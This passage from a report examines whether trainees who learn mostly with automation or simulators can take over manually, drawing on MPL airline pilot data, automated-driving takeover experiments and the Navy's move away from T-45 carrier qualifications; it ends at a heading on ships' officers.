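The multi-crew pilot licence moves much of a beginner's training from light aircraft to simulators. ICAO divides the course into four phases: core, basic, intermediate and advanced. Trainees learn to fly in the core phase, mostly in small Cessna, Diamond or Piper aeroplanes. After that they train mainly in simulators, in crews of two, using the airline's own procedures from early on. In the advanced phase they learn to fly a specific airliner, usually the Airbus A320.

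To check whether the new licence worked, ICAO officials analysed data on 15 programmes and 586 trainees (Rosenkrans, 2014, *Bright Prospects*). The trainees averaged about 286 hours of flight training, with about 85 in real aircraft and roughly 200, or 70 percent, in simulators. The rules required only 12 take-offs and landings in the airliner itself, but trainees needed about 14 on average, and one needed 36. Three of the training schools required at least 24.

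*Evidence-Based Training (EBT) in MPL Training* (AlHamad, 2024) gives a minimum of 240 hours for the multi-crew licence, not much lower than the 250 for a commercial licence, the traditional route. The routes differ mainly in where trainees spend those hours and what they practise. A commercial licence qualifies a pilot to command an aircraft that needs one pilot, while a multi-crew licence qualifies a pilot to be a first officer on an aircraft that needs two.

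In ICAO's data, the pass rate was 100 percent at every school but one, where it was 98 percent. But ICAO hadn't asked how many trainees had dropped out or failed along the way, and an official admitted that the number would have been useful. Graduates flew an average of 105 supervised flights, with a range of about 70 to 281, before their airlines fully cleared them. Some captains who had been nervous about flying with them came to prefer them to traditionally trained colleagues.

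On their first airline flights, graduates had most trouble with particular manoeuvres (about 21 cases) and with managing their workload. ICAO's officials were surprised that some also had trouble monitoring the flight in cruise, even though the course was designed around modern airline work. Precision approaches and normal landings were the next most common problems. Instructors resolved the vast majority of these problems by talking graduates through them, and very few graduates failed a manoeuvre. ICAO gave no comparable figures for traditional graduates, so we can't tell from this whether the new licence caused any of the problems.

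Officials partly credited the good results to selection, since in all 15 programmes the airline helped choose the students before they started. They also had no data yet on graduates who had become captains. BAA Training, which sells such courses, cites an IATA count of 4,018 graduates worldwide by March 2021 in *Why Airlines Are Banking on Quality MPL Programs*.

### Hard landings and long touchdowns

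Balkan, Soran and colleagues (2026) made a better comparison in *A Quantitative Analysis of the Impact of Traditional vs. MPL*, using the data that airliners record on every flight. They followed first officers in one airline's fleet from January 2024 to March 2025. Of these, 123 held the multi-crew licence and 251 had trained traditionally. Software flags a flight when, for example, the aeroplane touches down too hard or too far along the runway, and the researchers compared the rate of these flags per 1,000 flights in each group.

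The multi-crew group had significantly fewer hard landings (p = .008) and fewer long touchdowns (p < .001). It also did better on fuel imbalances and stall warnings. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the groups were the same. Balkan and colleagues conclude that their data do not support the claim that the new licence harms manual flying.

The result for long touchdowns is stronger than the one for hard landings. The researchers compared 17 kinds of event and seven measures of hand flying, and with 24 comparisons, about one would fall below the usual threshold of .05 by chance. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives about .002. Of the two results, only the one for long touchdowns meets it. Still, the multi-crew group did better on both, so they weren't simply avoiding hard landings by floating along the runway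 and touching down late.

The main difficulty is that the groups differed in more than their training. Airlines screen multi-crew students thoroughly at the start, whereas Fletcher notes that some traditional schools take almost anybody who wants to learn and rely on later tests to weed people out. The multi-crew pilots might therefore have landed better whichever course they had taken. The groups may also have differed in how long they had been flying or how often they flew by hand, and Ebbatson's results suggest that differences in recent practice alone could produce a gap in handling.

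All the data come from one fleet at one airline, so differences in that airline's courses or routes could also matter. A captain sits beside every first officer and can correct a bad approach before the software flags it.

Above all, these were routine flights. Landing smoothly takes control skill, but pilots land dozens of times a year with the runway in sight, which is a different task from taking over at night with false speed readings. The finding on stall warnings is the closest to such a takeover, but these warnings are rare in airline service and can occur without any failure of the automation. Nobody has yet tested first officers from both routes on something like Casner's three faults, though such a test would cost little compared with running the courses.

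The 2026 results are good evidence that trainees can do much of their hand practice in a simulator without becoming worse at ordinary landings. They do not show whether supervisors need hand practice, and even a perfect comparison would not, because both groups had it, the multi-crew pilots partly in simulators. No airline has tried training its co-pilots without hand practice. In aviation, naval pilots who let software do most of the work of a carrier landing are probably a closer case.

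Simulators may also be unable to teach some parts of flying. In 2013 Harmut Fabisch, a captain advising IATA, told an ICAO meeting that trainees can use a simulator to develop the handling skills for recovering from a dangerous attitude. In his view, only a real aircraft can teach them to act while startled, under strong accelerations, and against instinct, for instance by pushing the nose down when it already points at the ground. Rosenkrans reports that Fabisch wanted trainees to get this training early, in an aerobatic aeroplane. Some schools provided it, but others had no such aeroplanes. Fletcher adds that many simulators could not reproduce flight outside the normal range of speeds and attitudes.

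Rosenkrans (2014) reports in *Timely Refinements* that a few airlines began to change their traditional training after comparing its cadets with those from multi-crew programmes.

### What the rules require

Regulators agree that airline pilots must be able to fly by hand, but they mostly leave it to airlines to ensure that pilots practise. The main American guidance is *Flightpath Management* (2022), issued by the FAA, the country's aviation regulator, and still in force. It makes both the pilot at the controls and the monitoring pilot responsible for being "fully capable" of flying the aircraft by hand, and asks airlines to identify suitable opportunities for hand flying on normal flights. But it is only advice, and airlines may meet the underlying regulations in other ways.

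Leonidov traces how this advice developed. In 2013 the European regulator, EASA, recommended that airlines include hand flying in every pilot's regular training and encourage it on ordinary flights where practical. In 2017 the FAA suggested that airlines let pilots disconnect the autopilot as often as was safe. Since 2019 pilots have had to train in preventing and recovering from dangerous aircraft attitudes, both when they learn a new airliner and in their regular training.

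Pilots take a proficiency check every year, but Leonidov points out that no rule requires them to practise hand flying more often than that. The check usually includes only a short spell of hand flying within a larger exercise. Passing it may say little about how well a pilot flies by hand, since more than a fifth of the pilots in Ebbatson's study flew weakly shortly after passing one.

How often pilots should practise is still uncertain. Leonidov uses a formula in which skill falls by a constant proportion in each period without practice, and sets the minimum acceptable level at 80 percent of the starting level. If a skill falls by 30 percent in four months, it reaches that minimum after about two and a half months, so a yearly check would come far too late. But Leonidov takes the 30 percent from Casner and colleagues, who reported no such figure. They tested each pilot only once, and the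 four-month gap comes from the 1971 experiment. The formula is reasonable, but nobody has measured its most important number, the rate at which working airline pilots lose skill.

In 2011 the British regulator proposed a different remedy, recommending that trainees fly 10 percent more hours before starting on an airliner, with the extra time devoted to hand flying. Fletcher doubts that this would help, because recent practice matters more than total hours. That is a fair objection if the aim is to keep experienced pilots from getting rusty, but it is weaker for new pilots who never learned to handle a jet properly. The extra hours would help those pilots more in an airliner simulator than in a light aircraft.

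Some airlines encourage hand flying in quiet periods, while others prefer pilots to use as much automation as possible throughout the flight. Fletcher mentions an experienced first officer at an airline that preferred automation who could not complete an instrument approach by hand. It is unclear whether he had lost the skill or had never really acquired it in an airliner.

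## Drivers: how inexperienced people take over from automated cars

Beginners are easier to study in cars than in airliners. A university can recruit people who have just passed their driving test and put them through an emergency in a simulator. A few researchers have also included people who had never driven.

### What a takeover request involves

A Level 3 car usually signals a takeover request with a sound and a message on a screen. The warning time, or time budget, is the time between this signal and the moment when the car would hit the obstacle or reach conditions it can't handle. Most experimenters allow five to ten seconds. The regulations on automated lane keeping systems set ten seconds, according to *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge*, a project report published by the British government.

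An experiment by de Winter, Verschoor and colleagues (2024), in *Once a driver, always a driver*, is a good guide to how researchers score what happens next. In a simulator, 38 Porsche employees watched a comedy series while the car drove itself at 130 km/h, and then had to steer round roadworks. Reaction time ran from the request to the first movement of the steering wheel. (Others stop the clock when the driver switches off the automation, so seconds from different laboratories aren't directly comparable.)

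Time to collision is the distance to the obstacle divided by the car's current speed, and a driver's minimum time to collision measures how close they came to a crash. At 130 km/h a car covers 36 metres a second, so a seven-second warning comes about 250 metres before the roadworks. A driver who holds that speed and leaves the lane after five seconds has a minimum time to collision of two seconds, while a driver who brakes first has a longer one.

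Researchers judge smoothness by how gradually the driver changes lanes, how hard they brake, or how far the car wanders from the middle of its lane.

Reaction time had little connection with the other measures of takeover quality, and de Winter and colleagues think it is largely a reflex. Habits from ordinary driving were more informative. People who left long gaps behind the car in front when driving by hand also braked more in takeovers. People who changed lanes gradually by hand also did so after a takeover request (a correlation of 0.66, or 0.48 after allowing for driving experience). More experienced drivers changed lanes more gradually, probably because they could handle the simulated sports car's sharp steering.

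Driving after a takeover request is largely ordinary driving, and people bring to it their habits from driving by hand. This seems to favour hand practice, but all 38 participants held a licence, so they had all already learned to drive by hand.

### People who had never driven

Young and Stanton (2007), in *Back to the future*, measured how quickly skilled and unskilled drivers braked in a simulator under two levels of automation. Reaction times in both conditions were much longer than in earlier data from manual driving, though differences between the experiments may explain some of the gap.

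*The Influence of Driving Experience on Distraction Engagement in Automated Vehicles* (He and Donmez, 2019) describes another simulator study by Young and Stanton, which compared people who had never driven with learners, ordinary licence holders and people with advanced training. Everyone drove by hand, with adaptive cruise control (which adjusts the car's speed to the vehicle ahead), with automatic steering, and with both. They also had a second task to do whenever they had attention to spare. Cruise control improved performance on the second task most among the people who had never driven, presumably because controlling the speed had taken them the most effort. But Young and Stanton were measuring workload, not how well people took over, and the beginners who benefit most from automation may also have the most trouble taking back control.

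A Chinese experiment on takeovers included people without a licence, and they were the fastest. *Influence of conventional driving habits on takeover performance in joystick-controlled autonomous vehicles* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a real driverless van on a university campus. The van has no steering wheel or driver's seat, and a person takes over with a handheld controller. All 89 participants were young and had never used an automated vehicle, and the researchers trained them all on the controller first.

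In the first task, an experimenter told the participant to take over. The participant pressed the brake button, waited for the van to stop, selected drive, moved off, selected neutral and handed control back. In the second task, the participant had to notice a plastic barrier in the road and stop before reaching it.

| Group | Reaction time | Whole first task | Distance left before the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
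| No licence (28 people) | 1.53 s | 8.44 s | 3.90 m |
| Licence for under three months (33) | 1.60 s | 12.22 s | 4.24 m |
| Licence for over two years (28) | 2.23 s | 11.09 s | 5.32 m |

The differences in time were statistically significant. The differences in stopping distance fell just short of the usual threshold, and the groups braked about equally hard.

He, Liu and their co-workers attribute the slower times to habit. People who have learned to drive with a wheel and pedals need a moment to suppress their usual responses, and the experienced drivers said the controller felt very unfamiliar. The panel that designed the multi-crew pilot licence had a similar worry about light aircraft. But habit doesn't explain everything, because the newest licence holders were slower overall than the experienced drivers, whose habits should have been stronger. The researchers suggest that new drivers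 lack confidence and deliberate more.

The result supports training people directly for takeovers, since a short lesson on the controller was enough for people with no driving experience. But the van never went faster than 10 km/h, and its own software would have stopped it half a metre from the barrier. The first task mostly involved pressing buttons in the right order. Nobody had to judge whether there was room to pull out in front of another car, a judgement that having a licence ought to help with.

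In *Tools for transport*, Morris, Craig and Mirman (2021) consider the same possibility for ordinary cars with assistance systems. Novices might learn the systems more easily because, as a "blank canvas", they have no older idea of driving to get in the way. But many of the systems make sense only to somebody who understands traffic.

They also describe an on-road study in which learners handled the car fairly well, but 54 percent made at least one critical error, compared with 5 percent of licensed adults. The most common error was moving into the path of oncoming traffic. Learners seem to acquire control skills quickly and cognitive skills slowly, so a test that mostly involves stopping a slow van would miss most of what they lack.

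### New drivers and experienced drivers

At motorway speeds, experienced drivers take over more smoothly than novices, but apparently no faster. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Are novice drivers competent to take over control*, compared 24 novices with 24 experienced drivers in a simulator, with either five or seven seconds' warning. In some conditions the drivers also had a task that took their eyes off the road. The novices' evasive manoeuvres were considerably less stable, mainly in speed control and less so in steering. The two groups did not differ significantly in how long they took to switch off the automation or take over, or in how close they came to a collision.

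Experienced drivers also lost their advantage when drivers had been looking away from the road. One explanation is that looking away leaves both experienced and inexperienced drivers without the running mental picture that Bainbridge thought an operator needs, and that even experienced drivers can't rebuild it in five seconds. If that is right, practice at driving by hand helps least when drivers have been looking away, which Level 3 automation is designed to let them do.

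Chen and colleagues' findings of no difference are weaker evidence than the differences they did find, because an experiment with 24 people in each group has a good chance of detecting only large gaps, of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. Novices could be moderately slower, or have a moderately higher risk of collision, without this study detecting it.

Other researchers have found much the same pattern, however. *Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier work and concluded that driving experience was the only personal characteristic with consistent effects. Experienced drivers took over better than novices, in about the same time. Findings on age and sex were mixed. *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that *Is Driving Experience All That Matters?* (Zhang, Fard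 and colleagues, 2023) also found that novices took over less well.

In all these experiments, drivers were told when to act. At Level 2, drivers have to notice problems themselves, so it matters where they look while the car drives. He and Donmez compared novices, who had held a licence for less than three years, with drivers who had held one for at least eight. Some of them had a word-matching task on a screen beside the wheel, which they could do whenever they liked. When driving by hand, novices and experienced drivers tapped the screen about equally often, but with automated steering and speed control, novices tapped it more. Novices also looked at the screen for longer at a time, and automation widened that gap.

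This suggests that new drivers are less cautious about how much attention they take from the road once the car seems to be managing. Looking away could matter more than a slightly rougher lane change, because a driver who isn't looking won't start the manoeuvre. But only eight novices and eight experienced drivers did the task with the automation on. The novices in the study were also on average almost 13 years younger than the experienced drivers, so they may simply have been keener on screens. The automation didn't fail in the main drives, so He and Donmez couldn't measure any consequences of the extra glances.

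### Age, mileage and years with a licence

Some studies have found no such gap. In *Exploring Transitional Automation with New and Old Drivers*, Miller, Johns and colleagues (2016) had young new drivers, adults and older people take back control in a simulator after watching a film, reading, or supervising the car. Among those who finished the study, driving performance did not differ significantly between the age groups or the three activities. However, the researchers had to reject more than 30 percent of the older participants, many of whom had trouble hearing the instructions, understanding the tasks or remembering what to do. The study therefore overstates how well older people did compared with the rest. The result for new drivers is more reliable, and it is an exception to the usual pattern.

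Schnebelen and colleagues' 2025 experiment is the most demanding test of ordinary drivers. A simulated car followed another vehicle at 110 km/h while its driver read a text on a side screen. After about six minutes, the vehicle in front moved over and revealed a stationary car eight seconds ahead. Two faster cars were coming up in the left lane, and within three seconds of the request to take over, the first was in the driver's blind spot. The driver could squeeze between the two, slow down and pull out behind both, or stop.

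Each driver faced this once, because people who go through several takeovers learn what to expect. Of the 113 drivers whose results counted, 50 collided, mostly with the first of the fast cars. Most of the others braked hard and either stopped or waited for both cars to pass.

Schnebelen and colleagues had also measured 15 characteristics of each driver, including age, years with a licence, kilometres driven per year, and scores on tests of memory, attention and coordination. The model that best predicted who would crash used five of them, including annual mileage but not age or years with a licence.

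Mileage had a modest effect. Driving an extra 17,600 km a year (one standard deviation) multiplied the odds of avoiding a crash by about 1.25. For a driver with the group's average chance of 56 percent, that would raise it to about 61 percent. Spatial memory and the ability to follow a moving target with a mouse both had larger effects, and mileage alone did not distinguish the drivers who crashed from those who didn't.

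Oddly, people who were good at ignoring distractions crashed more. The researchers think they may have shut out the traffic while they were reading.

The model classified 80 of the 113 drivers correctly, whereas guessing "no crash" every time would have been right for 63. Some of that improvement may be luck, because the researchers picked the best of 32,767 possible combinations of measures. They also shuffled the five chosen measures at random 10,000 times, and no shuffled version did as well. But this test doesn't correct for having chosen those five from so many combinations.

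Still, the result fits Ebbatson's finding that recent hand-flown approaches predicted how well airline pilots flew, while total hours did not. If recent practice matters in the same way for drivers, years with a licence would be a poor measure of skill, because someone who passed the test 20 years ago may rarely drive. Studies that group drivers by those years may then understate the effect of practice. As with the pilots, though, more capable drivers may choose to practise more.

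### Can people learn to take over?

If taking over is a separate skill, a short course might help a novice more than thousands of kilometres of driving. Wang and colleagues tested this with 48 people, divided into three groups of 16. All had held a Chinese licence for less than a year, had driven under 5,000 km in that time and had never used driver assistance.

The baseline group learned only how to operate the system. The second group also had lessons on the system's limits, on how mental distraction slows a takeover, and on the driver's legal responsibility, with videos and reports of real crashes. The third group had the same lessons plus practice. An instructor broke a takeover into steps (scan the road and mirrors, disengage the automation, then choose a manoeuvre). The novices then performed it four times in the simulator, with feedback on their speed and accuracy after each attempt.

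Everyone then took one drive in which they had to take over four times, ahead of a construction zone or a bank of fog, with six or ten seconds' warning. Before each takeover, they were doing mental arithmetic or a memory task on a screen.

| Compared with the baseline group | Lessons only | Lessons and practice |
|---|---|---|
| Time to switch off the automation | 0.85 s shorter | 0.82 s shorter |
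| Share of time spent looking at the screen task before the request | 14.6 points lower | 22.8 points lower |
| Average distance from the lane's centre | No significant difference | 0.11 m less |
| Drivers' own rating of their workload (0 to 20) | No significant difference | 2.4 points lower |

Saving 0.85 seconds is useful, because a car at the simulated road's limit of 120 km/h covers 28 metres in that time. The lessons produced all of this gain, and practice did not make drivers react any faster. Both trained groups also took fewer glances of more than two seconds at the screen, and practice did not reduce these further.

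Practice did help in other ways. The third group looked at the mirrors and roadsides more than either of the others and found the takeovers less taxing. Its steering was only 11 centimetres better than the baseline group's and not significantly better than the lessons-only group's, although the paper concludes that it steered better than both.

The trained novices may have reacted faster because they were already partly supervising the car. Level 3 drivers are allowed to stop watching the road, but these novices did so less, and the ones who had practised also finished fewer of the on-screen tasks. Partial supervision is safer, but the benefit will last only if people keep it up after dozens of uneventful commutes, when they no longer remember the crash videos well.

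Wang and colleagues tested everyone straight after the training, so it is unclear whether the benefit would last a month. The experimenter also knew which training each participant had received. The four practice takeovers closely resembled the test, so the study is weak evidence about other kinds of emergency.

Schnebelen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that compared written materials, tutorials and practice at the wheel. The people who had practised regained control fastest, but they did not use their eyes any better. The Chinese study found almost the reverse, with practice broadening where people looked but not making them take over any faster. Perhaps the content of the practice explains the difference, since Wang and colleagues explicitly told their novices to check the mirrors.

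Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by DeGuzman and Donmez in which drivers trained on their responsibilities took over faster than drivers whose training listed the system's limitations.

Drivers learn some of this without taking a course. In *Drivers’ Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, 20 people drove an automated car in rush-hour traffic around San Francisco Bay. They took back control more quickly as they gained experience, and a period of automated driving had almost no effect on how they drove by hand afterwards. These were routine handovers, though, and a driver can become quick at those without ever having to take over with a stationary car ahead and the left lane full.

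### What guidance and driving tests require

Governments have begun to ask for training, mostly from carmakers. Wang and colleagues report that China's Ministry of Public Security issued guidelines in 2025, after several fatal crashes involving driving automation. The guidelines require carmakers to run thorough training programmes for users of Level 2 and Level 3 systems.

Guidance elsewhere is softer. The association of North American licensing authorities recommends that driver education cover what the systems can and can't do, how to switch them on and off, and the danger of relying on them too much. It also recommends training instructors on these topics. The American road safety regulator lists consumer education as a core safety consideration for automated driving. Britain's Department for Transport has mentioned in-car training modules, demonstrations at the point of sale, quick guides,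 online courses and simulators. Wang and colleagues conclude that no widely agreed standard exists.

Most of this would give drivers something like the lessons in the Chinese experiment. As Wang and colleagues describe it, none of it requires drivers to show that they can take over from an automated car before driving one. A dealership demonstration also reaches only the buyer, not the buyer's teenage child or the next owner.

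Driving tests have changed more slowly. In RAC's *Could smart cars send drivers back to school?*, the Nottingham researcher Emily Shaw says that training for automated vehicles has so far been the same as training for manual ones. Her group developed a procedure called CHAT, which helps drivers recall the checks to make before they take control. The University of Nottingham reports that this kind of training improved drivers' behaviour and their understanding of what the car could do. The RAC Foundation, which paid for the research, wants driving schools to change how they teach learners, and notes that the British test already includes satellite navigation. Its director thought it would be harder to inform the roughly 40 million people who already have a licence.

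An examiner would also need to know what good performance looks like. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, using experienced driving assessors and a "Wizard-of-Oz" vehicle, in which a person secretly does the work of the automation.

The Chinese team behind the joystick experiment proposes extra training and assessment for people who already hold a licence. The licence would then record that they can use automated vehicles. Like the official guidance, the proposal keeps the manual test and adds to it.

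### How far the results reach

Nearly everyone in these experiments had already learned to drive manually. Wang and colleagues' novices had passed a test within the past year, and Schnebelen's drivers had held a licence for at least two years and covered at least 2,000 km. The only people who had never driven were in one of Young and Stanton's four groups, or were among 28 students in a van moving at jogging speed. So the research mostly compares people who have a little manual driving practice with people who have a lot.

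Within that range, experience helps modestly, more by making control smoother than by making reactions faster. These modest differences are a poor guide to the effect of having no driving practice at all. Morris and colleagues note that young drivers' crash rates are highest immediately after they get a licence and fall rapidly over the first six months, which suggests that early practice matters much more than later practice. Lessons before the test may matter even more. A person who had only ever supervised a car would lack this early practice, and no published takeover experiment at motorway speed has tested such a person.

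People who have never driven by hand may also be slow to appear on the roads, because owners of cars that drive themselves only on motorways still drive by hand in towns. New drivers of these cars will get the least practice driving by hand on fast roads, where they have the least time to think when they take over.

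## Military operators: carrier landings, drones and ships' officers

The US Navy is training fighter pilots who may never land on an aircraft carrier without a computer's help. They have learned to fly, and they practise carrier-style landings by hand on a runway. But when they first land on a carrier, software does much of the work that earlier pilots spent months learning.

### What the Navy changed

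Until 2025, student fighter pilots finished flight school by landing a small training jet, the T-45 Goshawk, on a carrier. White (2025) reported in *Navy ends carrier landings as a requirement to earn ‘Wings of Gold’* that the last required landings took place in March 2025. Students bound for the F/A-18, the F-35C and the EA-18G now earn their wings without carrier landings and qualify at sea later, in the squadrons that teach them to fly those jets.

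TWZ's *Carrier Qualifications Axed From Graduation Requirements For New Navy Fighter Pilots* quotes the Navy as saying it made the change because the fleet had better technology and needed pilots sooner. Students must still do field carrier landing practice, flying the carrier pattern and landing on a runway ashore.

Foreign students and future pilots of the E-2 Hawkeye, a propeller-driven radar aircraft, still have to land the T-45 on a ship. The Hawkeye has no landing aid equivalent to the one on fighters, though the Navy has begun work on one. Fighter students can join them if there is room. In June 2026, only two of the 26 students who qualified aboard the *Dwight D. Eisenhower* were future fighter pilots (Trevithick, 2026, *Carrier Qualifications Still Happening For A Few Navy Fighter Pilots In Training*).

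### How Precision Landing Mode works

A pilot approaching a carrier has to control three things at once. The jet must stay on the glide slope, a descent path of about three degrees, and stay lined up with the moving deck. It must also hold the right angle of attack, the angle at which its wings meet the air, because that sets the height of the hook that catches a wire on the deck. If the nose is too high, the hook catches a wire before the wheels touch down and slams the jet onto the deck. If the nose is too low, the hook can skip over the wires and the pilot has to go around again, which naval pilots call a bolter.

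In a manual carrier landing, one correction creates the need for others. For example, pulling back on the stick to correct a low approach also raises the nose and slows the plane, so the pilot then has to add power. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Implementing Precision Landing Mode*, a pilot may make as many as 300 tiny adjustments in the last seconds of a manual landing.

Precision Landing Mode, which the Navy first fielded in 2016, separates the three jobs. Adjusting one no longer forces the pilot to adjust the others as much, according to Military Times reporter Ceder. When the pilot moves the stick to correct the descent, the software moves the flaps to change the lift and holds the nose steady. Experienced users often need fewer than ten corrections.

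With Precision Landing Mode, the pilot still watches the approach and steers, so the job is somewhere between flying and supervising. Since 1957 the Navy has also had a system that can land jets by itself, but it can't bring them aboard quickly enough.

The landing mode seems to work very well. The Naval Institute article says that the share of approaches ending in a successful landing rose from 92 to 98 percent, and that pilots boltered once in 598 passes. The article attributes the boarding rates to one of the mode's developers, who has an interest in them, but pilots' accounts agree. Rear Admiral Rich Brophy, then head of the Navy's air training, called the mode "the easiest thing ever" in the Lexington Institute's *For T-45 Replacement, Young Navy Carrier Pilots Need AI*. He also called it an absolutely different way of flying the approach.

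That difference is the Navy's best argument against the old qualification. The T-45 doesn't have the mode, so students spent weeks practising a technique they would hardly use again, and the practice was expensive and sometimes dangerous. The designers of the multi-crew pilot licence made much the same argument about training airline pilots in light aircraft.

### What practice in the trainer was worth

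The Navy grades every carrier landing and every practice landing ashore, so it has unusually good records of how the skill develops. In *Skill Acquisition and Decay in Aircraft Carrier Landings*, Panella, Roberts and Utterberg (2021) assembled nearly a million graded landings from 1997 to 2017, when the mode was not yet in general use.

They first asked whether pilots who did well at one stage also did well at the next.

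| Earlier landings | Later landings | Pilots | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-45, ashore | T-45, first carrier landings | 184 | 0.29 |
| F/A-18, ashore | F/A-18, first carrier landings | 136 | 0.18 |
| T-45, ashore | F/A-18, first carrier landings | 134 | 0.11 |

A correlation of 0.11 means that grades in the trainer accounted for about 1 percent of the differences between pilots in their first F/A-18 carrier landings. With 134 pilots, the true correlation could easily be zero.

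The T-45 may still have been very valuable as a trainer. Everyone in the sample had practised in it and passed. Even if that practice had taken every student from incompetent to competent, the small differences that remained between them might have predicted nothing.

The learning curves are more informative. Students improved steeply during their practice landings in the T-45, while pilots who had moved to the F/A-18 started at a fairly high level and improved much less. Panella and colleagues conclude that pilots acquired the skill in the trainer and refined it in the F/A-18. Students in the trainer also made the most unsafe approaches, which is a good reason to have them practice over a runway.

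The records also show how fast the skill decays, which nobody has measured properly for airline pilots. Most of the loss came between 10 and 50 days after a pilot's last landing. After gaps of 20 days or less, pilots were back to normal by their tenth landing. After longer gaps they hadn't fully recovered by then, though Panella and colleagues suspect that this is partly due to poor records.

So the skill a student gained from a handful of T-45 carrier landings would have faded long before the first F/A-18 carrier landing. The curves suggest that pilots retained some skill, since they did not start over in the F/A-18, but it may have come from the hundred or so practice landings ashore, which the Navy has kept for now.

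### The trial of 2022 to 2024

The Navy tested the change between 2022 and 2024, when some students went to the F/A-18 without having landed the T-45 on a carrier and others qualified first in the usual way. Lieutenant Commander Trevor Phillips-Levine, a career naval aviator, said in Sandboxx's *The Navy's plan for its next trainer jet* that the difference between the groups "was in the admin around the boat, not the landing itself." By "admin" he meant everything involved in getting around the ship, which he thought instructors needed to brief better.

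This is one of the few comparisons between people who had an earlier stage of hand training and people who skipped it. Control skill didn't suffer, presumably because the software does most of the controlling. The students' gaps were mostly cognitive, such as not knowing the procedures or what comes next.

This evidence is weak, though. Phillips-Levine gave no numbers, both groups had flown jets for about a year, and he was describing landings with a system that makes landing easy. A better test would have both groups land with the mode switched off, perhaps in a simulator, to see whether the gap was still limited to the admin.

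### When the software isn't available

Critics of the change worry about that case. In *We Will Pay for Compromising on the T-45 Replacement* (U.S. Naval Institute, 2020), a naval flight officer, who flies in the jet but doesn't pilot it, argued that technology always fails at some point and that pilots who survive fall back on good habits. The first time he and his pilot tried the mode at a ship, they had switched it on outside the conditions it was designed for, and everything looked and felt wrong. The pilot turned it off and landed the way he always had.

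Supporters answer that the mode now rarely fails on its own. By the end of 2020 the Navy had fitted its Super Hornets with a fully redundant version. NAVAIR, the command that develops the Navy's aircraft, reports in *Navy's latest flight control technology sustains safety in the skies* (2021) that this version works even on one engine. According to the Naval Institute article on the mode, any electrical damage bad enough to disable it would also make a manual landing impossible. If so, no emergency remains in which skill at landing by hand would help.

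That is a strong reply about broken equipment, and it turns the dispute into a factual question of how often the mode is unavailable in a jet that a person could still land. But in the flight officer's story, the software was working and the crew had used it wrongly, and redundant computers don't protect against that. War may also cause failures that engineers would not see in peacetime. The flight officer says that the mode uses data from the carrier, and jamming could affect every jet in the air on the same night.

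A 2022 accident shows how a pilot can end up landing without automated help. On 24 January an F-35C struck the back of the *Carl Vinson*'s deck in the South China Sea and slid into the water. The pilot ejected, and six people were hurt. According to FlightGlobal, the pilot had approached at 400 knots and turned hard over the ship, which left less time to prepare for landing, and had not switched on the system that manages engine thrust. The jet began to sink quickly, and the pilot added power only 2.6 seconds before impact, according to the investigation quoted in Defense News' *Pilot error caused F-35 carrier crash and plunge into South China Sea* (2023).

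Phillips-Levine fairly mentions this crash as a landing made without the mode. It also fits the critics' case, since a pilot without the software had a few seconds to notice the sink rate and correct it by hand. But this pilot had almost certainly landed a T-45 on a carrier as a student, and the U.S. Navy said the pilot was current on all qualifications. The old training didn't prevent the accident. The pilot seems to have missed which tasks the jet was handling and which it had left to the pilot, and practice in a T-45, which has no such modes, would hardly teach a pilot to keep track of this.

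Pilots who earned their wings after March 2025 are only now reaching the fleet, and crashes on deck are rare, so it will be years before anyone can use accident figures to assess them.

### The next trainer

The Navy plans to go further when it replaces the T-45, which it expects to fly until about 2040. Students in the new jet will fly the practice approach only as far as the wave-off, the point where a pilot breaks off and climbs away. They will learn the touchdown by "other means", according to TWZ's *Navy's T-45 Replacement Will Not Be Capable Of Making Carrier Landing*. Those means will probably be simulators. Under this plan, future fighter pilots will make their first full carrier-style landing in a front-line aircraft.

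A Navy programme manager told Trevithick in July 2026 that the training system as a whole must still be able to teach students to land on a carrier, and that it was too early to discuss the syllabus. But Sierra Nevada, the only company whose jet was designed for practice touchdowns, decided not to bid, which removes one way of bringing them back, as Newdick and Trevithick (2026) report in *The Beechcraft M-346N Is The Only Known Aircraft Left*. Its executives had argued loudly that carrier pilots need muscle memory for landing on a bad night. They had a commercial interest in that argument, but many pilots without one agree.

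The plan removes the part of hand practice that Panella and colleagues found most productive, at the stage where students learned most from it. The landing trial doesn't cover this step. I expect simulators to replace some of that practice, but the Navy's evidence so far comes from students who still touched down on runways.

### Drone crews who were never pilots

A person can operate a drone without ever having flown an aircraft. The US Air Force at first chose its Predator operators from officers who had already flown crewed aircraft. In *Impact of Prior Flight Experience on Learning Predator UAV Operator Skills* (2002), the Air Force researchers Schreiber, Lyon, Martin and Confer tested whether operators needed that experience. Seven groups, ranging from people who had never flown to experienced Predator pilots, performed basic manoeuvres, landings and reconnaissance in a simulator.

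People with no flying experience generally needed more practice to learn the manoeuvres and the landing. But people with fairly modest experience of a suitable aircraft did about as well as the seasoned pilots whom the Air Force was choosing for the job. This resembles the pattern among drivers, where the first stretch of practice seems to matter most. Pilots flew the Predator by hand and landed it by looking through a camera in its nose, so the study is about learning to fly remotely and is weaker evidence about supervising a machine that flies itself.

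The US Army took the other route. Its Gray Eagle, a close relative of the Predator, takes off and lands automatically, and its operators are enlisted soldiers who don't need a pilot's qualification. The two services' accident rates are hard to compare because they also reflect different engines, missions, weather and maintenance. Even a clearly lower rate for the Army would show only that automatic landing is safer than landing through a camera. That would support removing the human takeover, but it wouldn't show that the Army's operators could land the aircraft themselves.

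Accident reports show that the operators' skill is only part of the problem. In *Human factors in remotely piloted aircraft operations*, Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable (2006) examined 221 American military drone accidents and found human causes in about 60 percent. The typical causes differed between services, and in the Air Force they often involved the design of the control station. The Air Force has since added automatic take-off and landing to the Predator's successor, the Reaper.

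### Ships' officers and the CD-ROMs

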